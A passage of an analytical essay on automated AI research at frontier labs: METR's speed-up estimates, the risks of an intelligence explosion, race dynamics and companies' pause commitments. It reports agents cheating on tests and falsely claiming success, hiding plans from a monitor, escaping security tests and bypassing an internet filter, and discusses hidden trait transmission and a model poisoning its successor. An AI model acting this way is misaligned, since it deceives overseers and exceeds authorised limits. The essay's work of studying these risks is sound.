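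Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

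Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores are the public part of METR's evidence, not the main reason for its conclusion. If he is right, correcting the scores does limited damage to the conclusion, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of redacted evidence. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team did not entirely agree.

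METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because METR depends on donations and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Its conclusion also went further than Anthropic's public statements at the time. The doubling of benchmark progress is therefore fairly well supported for Anthropic on tasks that are easy to grade, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

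Anthropic's position shifted during these months. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

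METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the acceleration was a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data did not support a claim as precise as "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

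That threshold is stricter than a simple doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI has to be a plausible cause. METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio lower than 1.9 by Anthropic's definition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, still concluded from it that Anthropic had met the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that a filing made after the November amendment contains the same conclusion, based on the current pace and the company's expectations for its next models.

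### A doubled pace or a rising one

None of this shows that the acceleration is self-sustaining. If Anthropic's pace doubled and then stayed at that level, the third premise of the threshold argument would still be false.

METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months, and it says that the speed-up may itself be increasing. 80,000 Hours describes how, after two years' worth of progress in one year, the next two years' worth might take six months, then three months, then six weeks. However many of these intervals follow, they add up to no more than one year. Cotra similarly writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the halving is an assumption, because one change in the rate of progress can't show whether another will follow.

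The table compares how many points Anthropic's index would gain after October 2026 under three possibilities. By dprkay's reading of the graph, the index now rises by about 29 points a year.

| Months | Pace stays the same | Each 29 points take 10% less time than the last | Each 29 points take half as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 14.5 | 16 | 29 |
| 12 | 29 | 33 | no limit |
| 24 | 58 | 70 | no limit |

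Six months of new scores would be enough to detect the extreme case. A gentle acceleration would be much harder to see, because it would add less than two points in that time, about the gap between an unreleased Anthropic model and the public model with the same date. Even after a year, one unusually good or bad model could hide the difference. The index would also need new, harder tests to keep working at higher scores.

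A rising curve would not be enough either, because Anthropic is also adding staff and chips. Along with the scores, outsiders would need to know how many researchers it has and how much compute it uses for experiments and training. If progress kept speeding up while those inputs grew no faster than before, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger. If progress slowed whenever the company added chips more slowly, agents would be making good use of extra compute but could not replace it.

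A company could test the loop more directly by giving some research teams its newest agent and others the one from six months earlier, then comparing how much each group improves the training process. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might accept a slightly older version. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether each one adds as much to research as the last. The trial would also replace the staff surveys that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate a gain of roughly 9% per point on the capability index, compared with a threshold of about 15%.

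Outsiders can watch for less direct signs of a speedup. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest sign, and also looks at revenue and the price of renting compute. If algorithms improve much faster than companies can add chips, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price of renting it should rise. But prices can also rise because a factory is late or because more customers want today's models. A rise in compute prices would be stronger evidence if several companies also progressed faster at the same time, since they can't all be catching up with one another.

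## The dangers of crossing the threshold

Chan and colleagues call for urgent preparation for an intelligence explosion because they see three dangers: AI's abilities could grow faster than safeguards, people could lose oversight of the systems they build, and one company or state could gain a decisive lead. They also think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades.

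Goldstein (2026) goes further in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* and expects the development of advanced models to become "instantaneous". That can't happen while a company has to train each new model, but none of the three dangers requires development that fast.

### Safeguards that take time to build

Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. If a vaccine took two months to design and ten months to test, make and deliver, AI that made design ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 10.2. If a new threat took 12 months to create, all of it design work, the same AI would cut that to 1.2 months.

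This example exaggerates the gap, because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory work. The argument only requires that defence depends more than attack does on work that AI can't speed up much. Governments can also do some of this slow work in advance, such as building vaccine factories. But the danger is greater if models that could help make biological weapons appear before their developers have good safeguards against misuse.

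In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack, since both can run at the speed of AI. But Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that defenders now struggle to patch such flaws fast enough. Digital defence is faster than medicine because a patch doesn't have to be manufactured, but people still have to check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine.

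### How a flaw could reach a successor

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intended. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. For that to happen:

1. a model has to acquire an aim or habit that nobody intended;
2. its developers have to miss it or fail to remove it;
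3. it has to pass into the next model;
4. it has to persist or grow over several generations;
5. a later model has to act on it in a way that people can't stop.

Models acquire unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company, while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, unknowingly gave higher rewards to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. This harmless habit then spread to answers without that personality. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites more worrying behavior in tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

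Developers may also find it harder to notice such habits as AI writes and reviews more of the code. At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged into the main code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's public site. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research may lose the expertise they need to check it.

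The habit of mentioning goblins also carried over to a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI uses some model-written answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It had started training GPT-5.5 before it traced the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI has since filtered creature words out of its training data, which a company can do only when it knows what to look for.

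Filtering training data may not always keep one model's traits out of another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers removed every reference to it. The same happened with computer code and mathematical reasoning. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, which is more likely within one company than between two.

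How much this matters for commercial models is uncertain. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and that the mechanism remains unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, companies that retrain all of a model's weights face less risk. However, the paper focuses on open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment also passes to the student when the teacher gives feedback on the student's answers instead of providing answers to copy.

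There is much less evidence that a harmful trait would grow over several generations. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. If each generation did it 1.5 times as often as the last, the rate would reach about one in 170 after ten generations. If developers instead halved the rate each generation, it would fall to about one in ten million. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that a common kind of training, which rewards a model for responding consistently, can amplify existing misalignment. But it took deliberate training on bad data to make a model coherently misaligned in the first place.

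The claim that a later model would act on an inherited aim and defeat human control is conjecture. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the bounds of a security test and broke into another company's systems. This is evidence that agents can escape containment, but not that they inherit harmful aims. Chan and colleagues also fear that a misaligned system might deliberately "poison" the development of its successor. That would be more dangerous than an accident because the system would try to hide what it had done, but it is also conjecture.

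### A decisive lead

States, companies and branches of government can check each other only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would end that balance. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. A small group with secret access to the best model could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a leader who had automated much of the state would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

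Leads in AI tend to be short. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and Goldstein thinks the American lead over China comes mainly from better access to compute, which China is determined to match. But a delay of a few months matters more when progress is faster. The table shows how much AI would advance during a ten-month wait for a vaccine, and how far ahead a company would be of a rival that follows the same path six months later. Both are measured in months of progress at today's pace.

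| Pace of AI progress | Progress during a ten-month wait | Lead over the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's pace | 10 | 6 |
| Twice today's pace, then constant | 20 | 12 |
| Doubling every six months, after six months | 56 | 12 |
| Doubling every six months, after a year | 112 | 24 |
| Doubling every six months, after 18 months | 224 | 48 |

If the pace doubles only once, the lead grows to a year's worth of progress and stays there. If the pace keeps doubling, the rival is always six months behind in time but falls further and further behind in ability. A decisive lead is therefore the danger that depends most on a self-sustaining loop. (The doubling every six months is only an illustration, and the limits described in earlier sections would end it at some point.)

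Even a large lead in AI would take time to become power over others, because a better weapon design is no use until someone builds the weapon. Attacks on computer systems are the main exception. But a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might threaten or attack the rival first, even if the loop would never have sustained itself.

### What a constant speed-up is enough for

A software-driven intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires self-sustaining acceleration, but most of the harms they describe could occur without it. Biological and cyber attacks depend on what AI can do, and even a constant speed-up would bring the necessary abilities sooner. Flaws can pass from one model to the next at any pace, and people lose oversight when they stop checking the work, however fast it goes.

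Anthropic describes a future in which people still set the direction of research and judge the results, but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It warns that the same productivity could let a government watch its whole population, or let a propagandist tailor manipulation to each individual. Some power could therefore become more concentrated even if AI never improves itself autonomously.

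A self-sustaining loop would make these dangers harder to manage because it would keep shrinking the time available. A government that knew progress had doubled in speed could start building its defences earlier, but if the speed kept rising, it would not know how early to start. Companies would also give up more progress by testing carefully. A company that spends three months inspecting a model before letting it build the next one gives up three months of progress at today's pace. If progress were eight times faster, the same inspection would give up as much progress as is now made in two years.

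A company doesn't have to cross the threshold to face this problem, because the initial jump when AI replaces human researchers could leave society almost as little time as the start of a real explosion would.

### Whether AI can do the safety research too

If AI speeds up all research, it might also speed up work on AI safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. A separate program scored each trained model on public tests of the problem and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's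 general abilities.

The agents found methods that helped with all ten problems. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score was probably partly due to luck. The comparison therefore shows the value of being able to test many ideas easily, but is much weaker evidence of who has better ideas.

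Another trial was closer to what recursive self-improvement would require. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet was optimizing its score on the same kind of simulated audit that the researchers used to judge it. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks.

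A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the flagged attempts produced a method that the study reported. However, Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the same model did the research and judged whether it was honest. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

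The study's main limitation is that every problem in it already had a test. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the hardest part of safety research is deciding what all the tests together imply about a new system. People are often wrong about such questions, so agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

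They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on one unproven assumption. Suppose the odds that the model is secretly pursuing its own aims start out even, and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers provide no evidence of safety, the probability is about 5%. More papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Agents that share the same weights and training are especially likely to produce papers with the same hidden weakness.

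Safety research may also speed up less than the rest of AI research. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They think alignment might therefore improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to measure. AI will probably make safety research much more productive, but the second danger depends on whether safety research keeps up with the rest of AI research.

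### Slow institutions and time to react

AI may become superhuman at a few things, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it is superhuman at everything. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time. It would help least against cyberattacks, because superhuman skill at cybersecurity is enough to make them dangerous.

The world outside the companies also changes slowly. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence can't shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects, or the time a constitution requires between elections. New technologies need experiments, supply chains and often a regulator's approval. These constraints would delay many of the harms, especially those that require factories or wide adoption. But they would also delay vaccines and new laws, so they protect people only where the remedy arrives before the harm.

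Critics doubt that anything so sudden is coming. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who sees AI-written code as evidence of a helpful tool, not of "a great leap". He expects progress to continue and says it may or may not speed up. His reading of the code figures was reasonable in June 2026, but METR's later measurements at Anthropic make some speed-up more likely than he suggested.

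If the loop is gradual, companies and governments will have time to notice and correct problems, and companies have already paused some work after incidents. That is the best reason to think that crossing the threshold need not end in catastrophe. But a gradual loop and a fast one may look alike for the first year or more, and legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A government that waits until it can tell them apart may therefore have time to react only if the loop is gradual.

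## Why companies press on, and what restrains them

The fourth premise of the threshold argument is that competing firms will cross the self-sustaining threshold. A firm may do so even if its managers aren't reckless, because it keeps most of the gain while other people bear most of the risk, and because its rivals would go ahead even if it stopped.

### Who pays for a disaster

Suppose continuing automated research earns a firm 100 but adds a 1% risk of a disaster. The disaster would cost the firm 400, which is everything it owns, and would cost everyone together 100,000. The firm weighs its gain of 100 against an expected loss of 4 (1% of 400), so it continues. The expected loss to society is 1,000 (1% of 100,000). Customers also gain from better AI, but those gains would have to exceed 900 for society to come out ahead.

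Suppose rivals would create nine-tenths of that risk even if the firm stopped. The firm's decision then changes the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so it counts an expected loss of 0.4 from continuing. Stopping also helps everyone else less, lowering society's expected loss by 100 instead of 1,000.

Some managers give a disaster far more weight than the firm's financial loss would justify, partly because they could die in it. If they count it as a loss of 20,000, stopping alone reduces their expected loss by 20 but costs 100, so they continue. A binding agreement that stopped every firm would reduce each manager's expected loss by 200 for the same cost of 100. These managers can therefore sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. A manager who counts only the firm's own loss of 400 would not want the agreement, because it would reduce that expected loss by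 just 4.

Liability law could narrow the gap by making the firm pay for harm to others. But with a 1% risk of disaster, this firm would stop only if it expected to pay more than 10,000 afterwards, and it has 400. Insurance normally helps, because an insurer can pay claims larger than the firm's assets and charge more for riskier behaviour. However, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

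In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, so this focus is unsurprising, but the people who would bear most of the harm receive no comparable document.

### A model of the race

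*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

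A high μ means that skill largely decides the race and cutting corners helps a team little. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when these effects balance:

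s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams choose full safety, four choose half and ten choose a fifth. Each added rival makes a team less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking a risk, while the advantage it gains from cutting a corner stays the same.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the probability of disaster with μ at 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

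| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When every team's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second-best team. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

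The general pattern has two exceptions. First, when both μ and e are low, teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than teams that know everyone's. Second, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

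Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues implies that firms with such short leads will skimp on safety, and that publishing precise measures of each firm's progress could make matters worse. That partly supports Anthropic's case for redacting METR's findings about its speed-up, although a firm could give the figures to a regulator in confidence. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which their other remedies, such as joint projects and agreements, depend on.

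The probabilities in the table are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified race with a single finish, in which each team chooses its level of safety once and a losing team can't cause a disaster. Real firms release many AI models and can change course after an accident, and a firm in third place could still have a very serious one.

### What holds real firms back

Even a small accident can be expensive for the firm that causes it. Victims can sue, and business customers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. Firms that depend on a few well-known people also have those people's reputations to protect. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business.

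Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But each firm knows that its rivals would suffer some of the consequences of its own carelessness, so the threat of new rules restrains the industry less than it would if there were only one company.

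Anthropic's shareholders would struggle to force it to hurry. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders control. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so in practice the founders will largely run the company. If they wanted to slow down, the law would give them room, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh other interests against profit.

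AI companies also have the money to press on. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, 13 times its third-quarter compute bill. But it has also committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to the business. Its models go out of date quickly, so a long pause would leave it with those bills and with products that customers no longer preferred. Anthropic could survive a pause of a few months, but it might lose its place among the leaders.

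Safety work also competes with other work for money and chips. Anthropic calls it "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. During a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That isn't necessarily too little, because some safety work needs people more than chips. But a firm that considers only its own potential losses would probably spend less on safety than one that considers everyone's.

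### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models and implied that the company would stop if it couldn't provide them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay on the policy's history, reports a critic's claim that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". A binding promise could in principle solve part of the race problem, because it would prevent a firm from giving in to pressure later.

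However, the original text let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them, and the company loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. According to the essay, the company was worth more at each step.

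Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one such change in May 2025. Anthropic had promised that by the time a model reached its third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth, including tests to give early warning that a model was approaching that level. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, it had published broad thresholds for the fourth level but not those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Readers would have had to compare the versions to learn that the promise no longer applied.

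On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its rivals continued. The new policy instead commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

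Kaplan reasons like the firm whose rivals create nine-tenths of the risk. His argument is valid on its own terms, but every leading firm can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. It also understates what a leader could achieve by stopping alone. If Anthropic stopped making better models, its rivals would have one fewer competitor close behind them, and in the race model that makes the remaining teams safer in most cases.

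The promise to match rivals is weak for a similar reason. If two firms each promise to be as careful as the other, they keep their promises whether both are very careful or both are careless. The condition about a significant lead is more useful and resembles the race model's result that a leader can take more safety precautions when the second team is far behind. But it may never apply in an industry where leads last a few months.

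Anthropic took the same position before its share sale. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does too. It also told investors that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Wharton professor David Hsu, quoted by CBS News, called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk. The company has told its investors about the danger and plans to go on regardless, which is what matters for the premise.

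### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some work in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and that the company then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

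OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company halted that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI planned to resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

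OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

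All of these measures responded to agents that had escaped their limits or might do so. Neither company reported stopping because its models were improving too quickly or because AI was doing too much of its research. A firm has strong selfish reasons to fix a security failure, because it faces the lawsuits, investigations and lost customers itself. The pauses are therefore good evidence that firms will stop when a danger is visible and expensive to them, but weak evidence of what they would do about a danger that falls mostly on others.

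The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same agents do the research. If OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools, those models could not write training code or run experiments. The September pause therefore also slowed recursive self-improvement while it lasted. But OpenAI's researchers used about four times as much agent work per day in October as in late August, so the pause did not reduce the company's reliance on agents for long.

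Shelving the release was probably the most expensive decision, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. This decision too had a commercial motive, since customers would have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions. Mowshowitz was soon writing about the expected 6.2 versions of OpenAI's models, which suggests that people who follow the company saw the decision as a delay rather than a retreat. A company can also withhold a model from customers while using it internally, where it would do the most to speed up research.

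### Slowing down together

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" addresses self-improvement directly. Its signatories include the chief scientists and co-founders of several leading companies, as well as the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. In the text reproduced in Clark's newsletter, they warn of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the statement does not commit anyone to slowing down now.

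Anthropic had argued for a similar option in a June essay, writing that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudan University notes in its summary that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's condition that several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree. According to Yang's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, the company doubts that such an agreement would be easy, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who continued while the others paused might take the lead.

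Some observers regarded the essay as marketing. On the day Anthropic published it, the company's president explained at a conference why the stock market suited a business with such high costs. The investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic's leaders of seeking rules that would entrench them. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in valuation, and an agreement that stopped all companies from advancing would favour whoever was ahead. Anthropic's possible gain is a reason to examine the terms of any pause carefully, but not to reject the idea, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects other people.

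Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a test of the company's sincerity that Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard, who does not favour a slowdown, argued that the frontier would by definition stop advancing and that power would be more evenly shared. His first claim seems wrong. The second-best laboratory could use the best model to overtake the leader, and the old leader could then use the new best model to regain the lead. The frontier could advance this way indefinitely. But the proposal shows that a leader could give up part of its advantage without stopping all research.

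On 12 September Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right".

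Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and offered his own company's delay as an example of restraint. A joint slowdown needs every firm near the frontier, so one doubter matters a great deal. The rivals also made firm promises only about the least burdensome step, admitting evaluators, which takes some staff time and risks leaking secrets but doesn't require a company to delay training its next model.

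### Self-improvement thresholds in company policies

A company's safety policy could restrain it more than a public statement would, if the policy named a threshold and required the company to stop there. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What the company promises | Who decides |
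| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause | Public reports on risk and safety efforts that match rivals' | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI as useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer | Stronger security | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
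| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Security and safety reviews | Google's internal bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Stricter security and safety reviews | The same |

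The definitions differ so much that a company could meet one and still be far from meeting another. A company making progress at twice the earlier pace might meet Anthropic's definition but remain well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's automation threshold is the closest to full automation as economists model it, because it includes cost. But an AI system could speed up research a great deal before it could replace a whole team.

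None of the definitions directly tests whether progress sustains itself. A constant fivefold speed-up that lasted several months would meet OpenAI's second test for "Critical", even if the next model didn't increase it further. This is probably the right choice for safety, since a very fast but steady pace would be dangerous enough. But a company using a speed test may recognise the change only months after it began, and METR's analysis at Anthropic showed how much the result can depend on the method.

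OpenAI's promise to halt at the "Critical" level is the strongest in the table. But the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The company can also rewrite its rules, as it announced in August 2026 that it would, so the halt depends on its willingness to keep the promise.

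Anthropic's policy has faced something like a real test, because the company has concluded that it meets the policy's threshold. It based this conclusion partly on what it expected from its next models, so it evidently still intended to make them. Under the 2023 policy, the obvious question would have been whether the company had to stop, but the 2026 policy requires it to explain the risks and proceed carefully.

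METR's review of Anthropic gave outsiders more information than any of these policies guarantees, but METR could not order the company to do anything. The fourth premise is therefore well supported insofar as it claims that companies will approach the threshold. It is less certain that they would cross it, partly because nobody knows where it is and partly because a public authority might act first.

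### Reporting, the White House accord and the law

Chan and colleagues think governments first need to see what is happening inside the companies, so they suggest that leading developers report a standard set of figures to governments and independent auditors. To estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, officials would need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. To detect the start of one, they would need to know the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The companies would also report how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, how they supervise it, and any incidents involving models they use internally.

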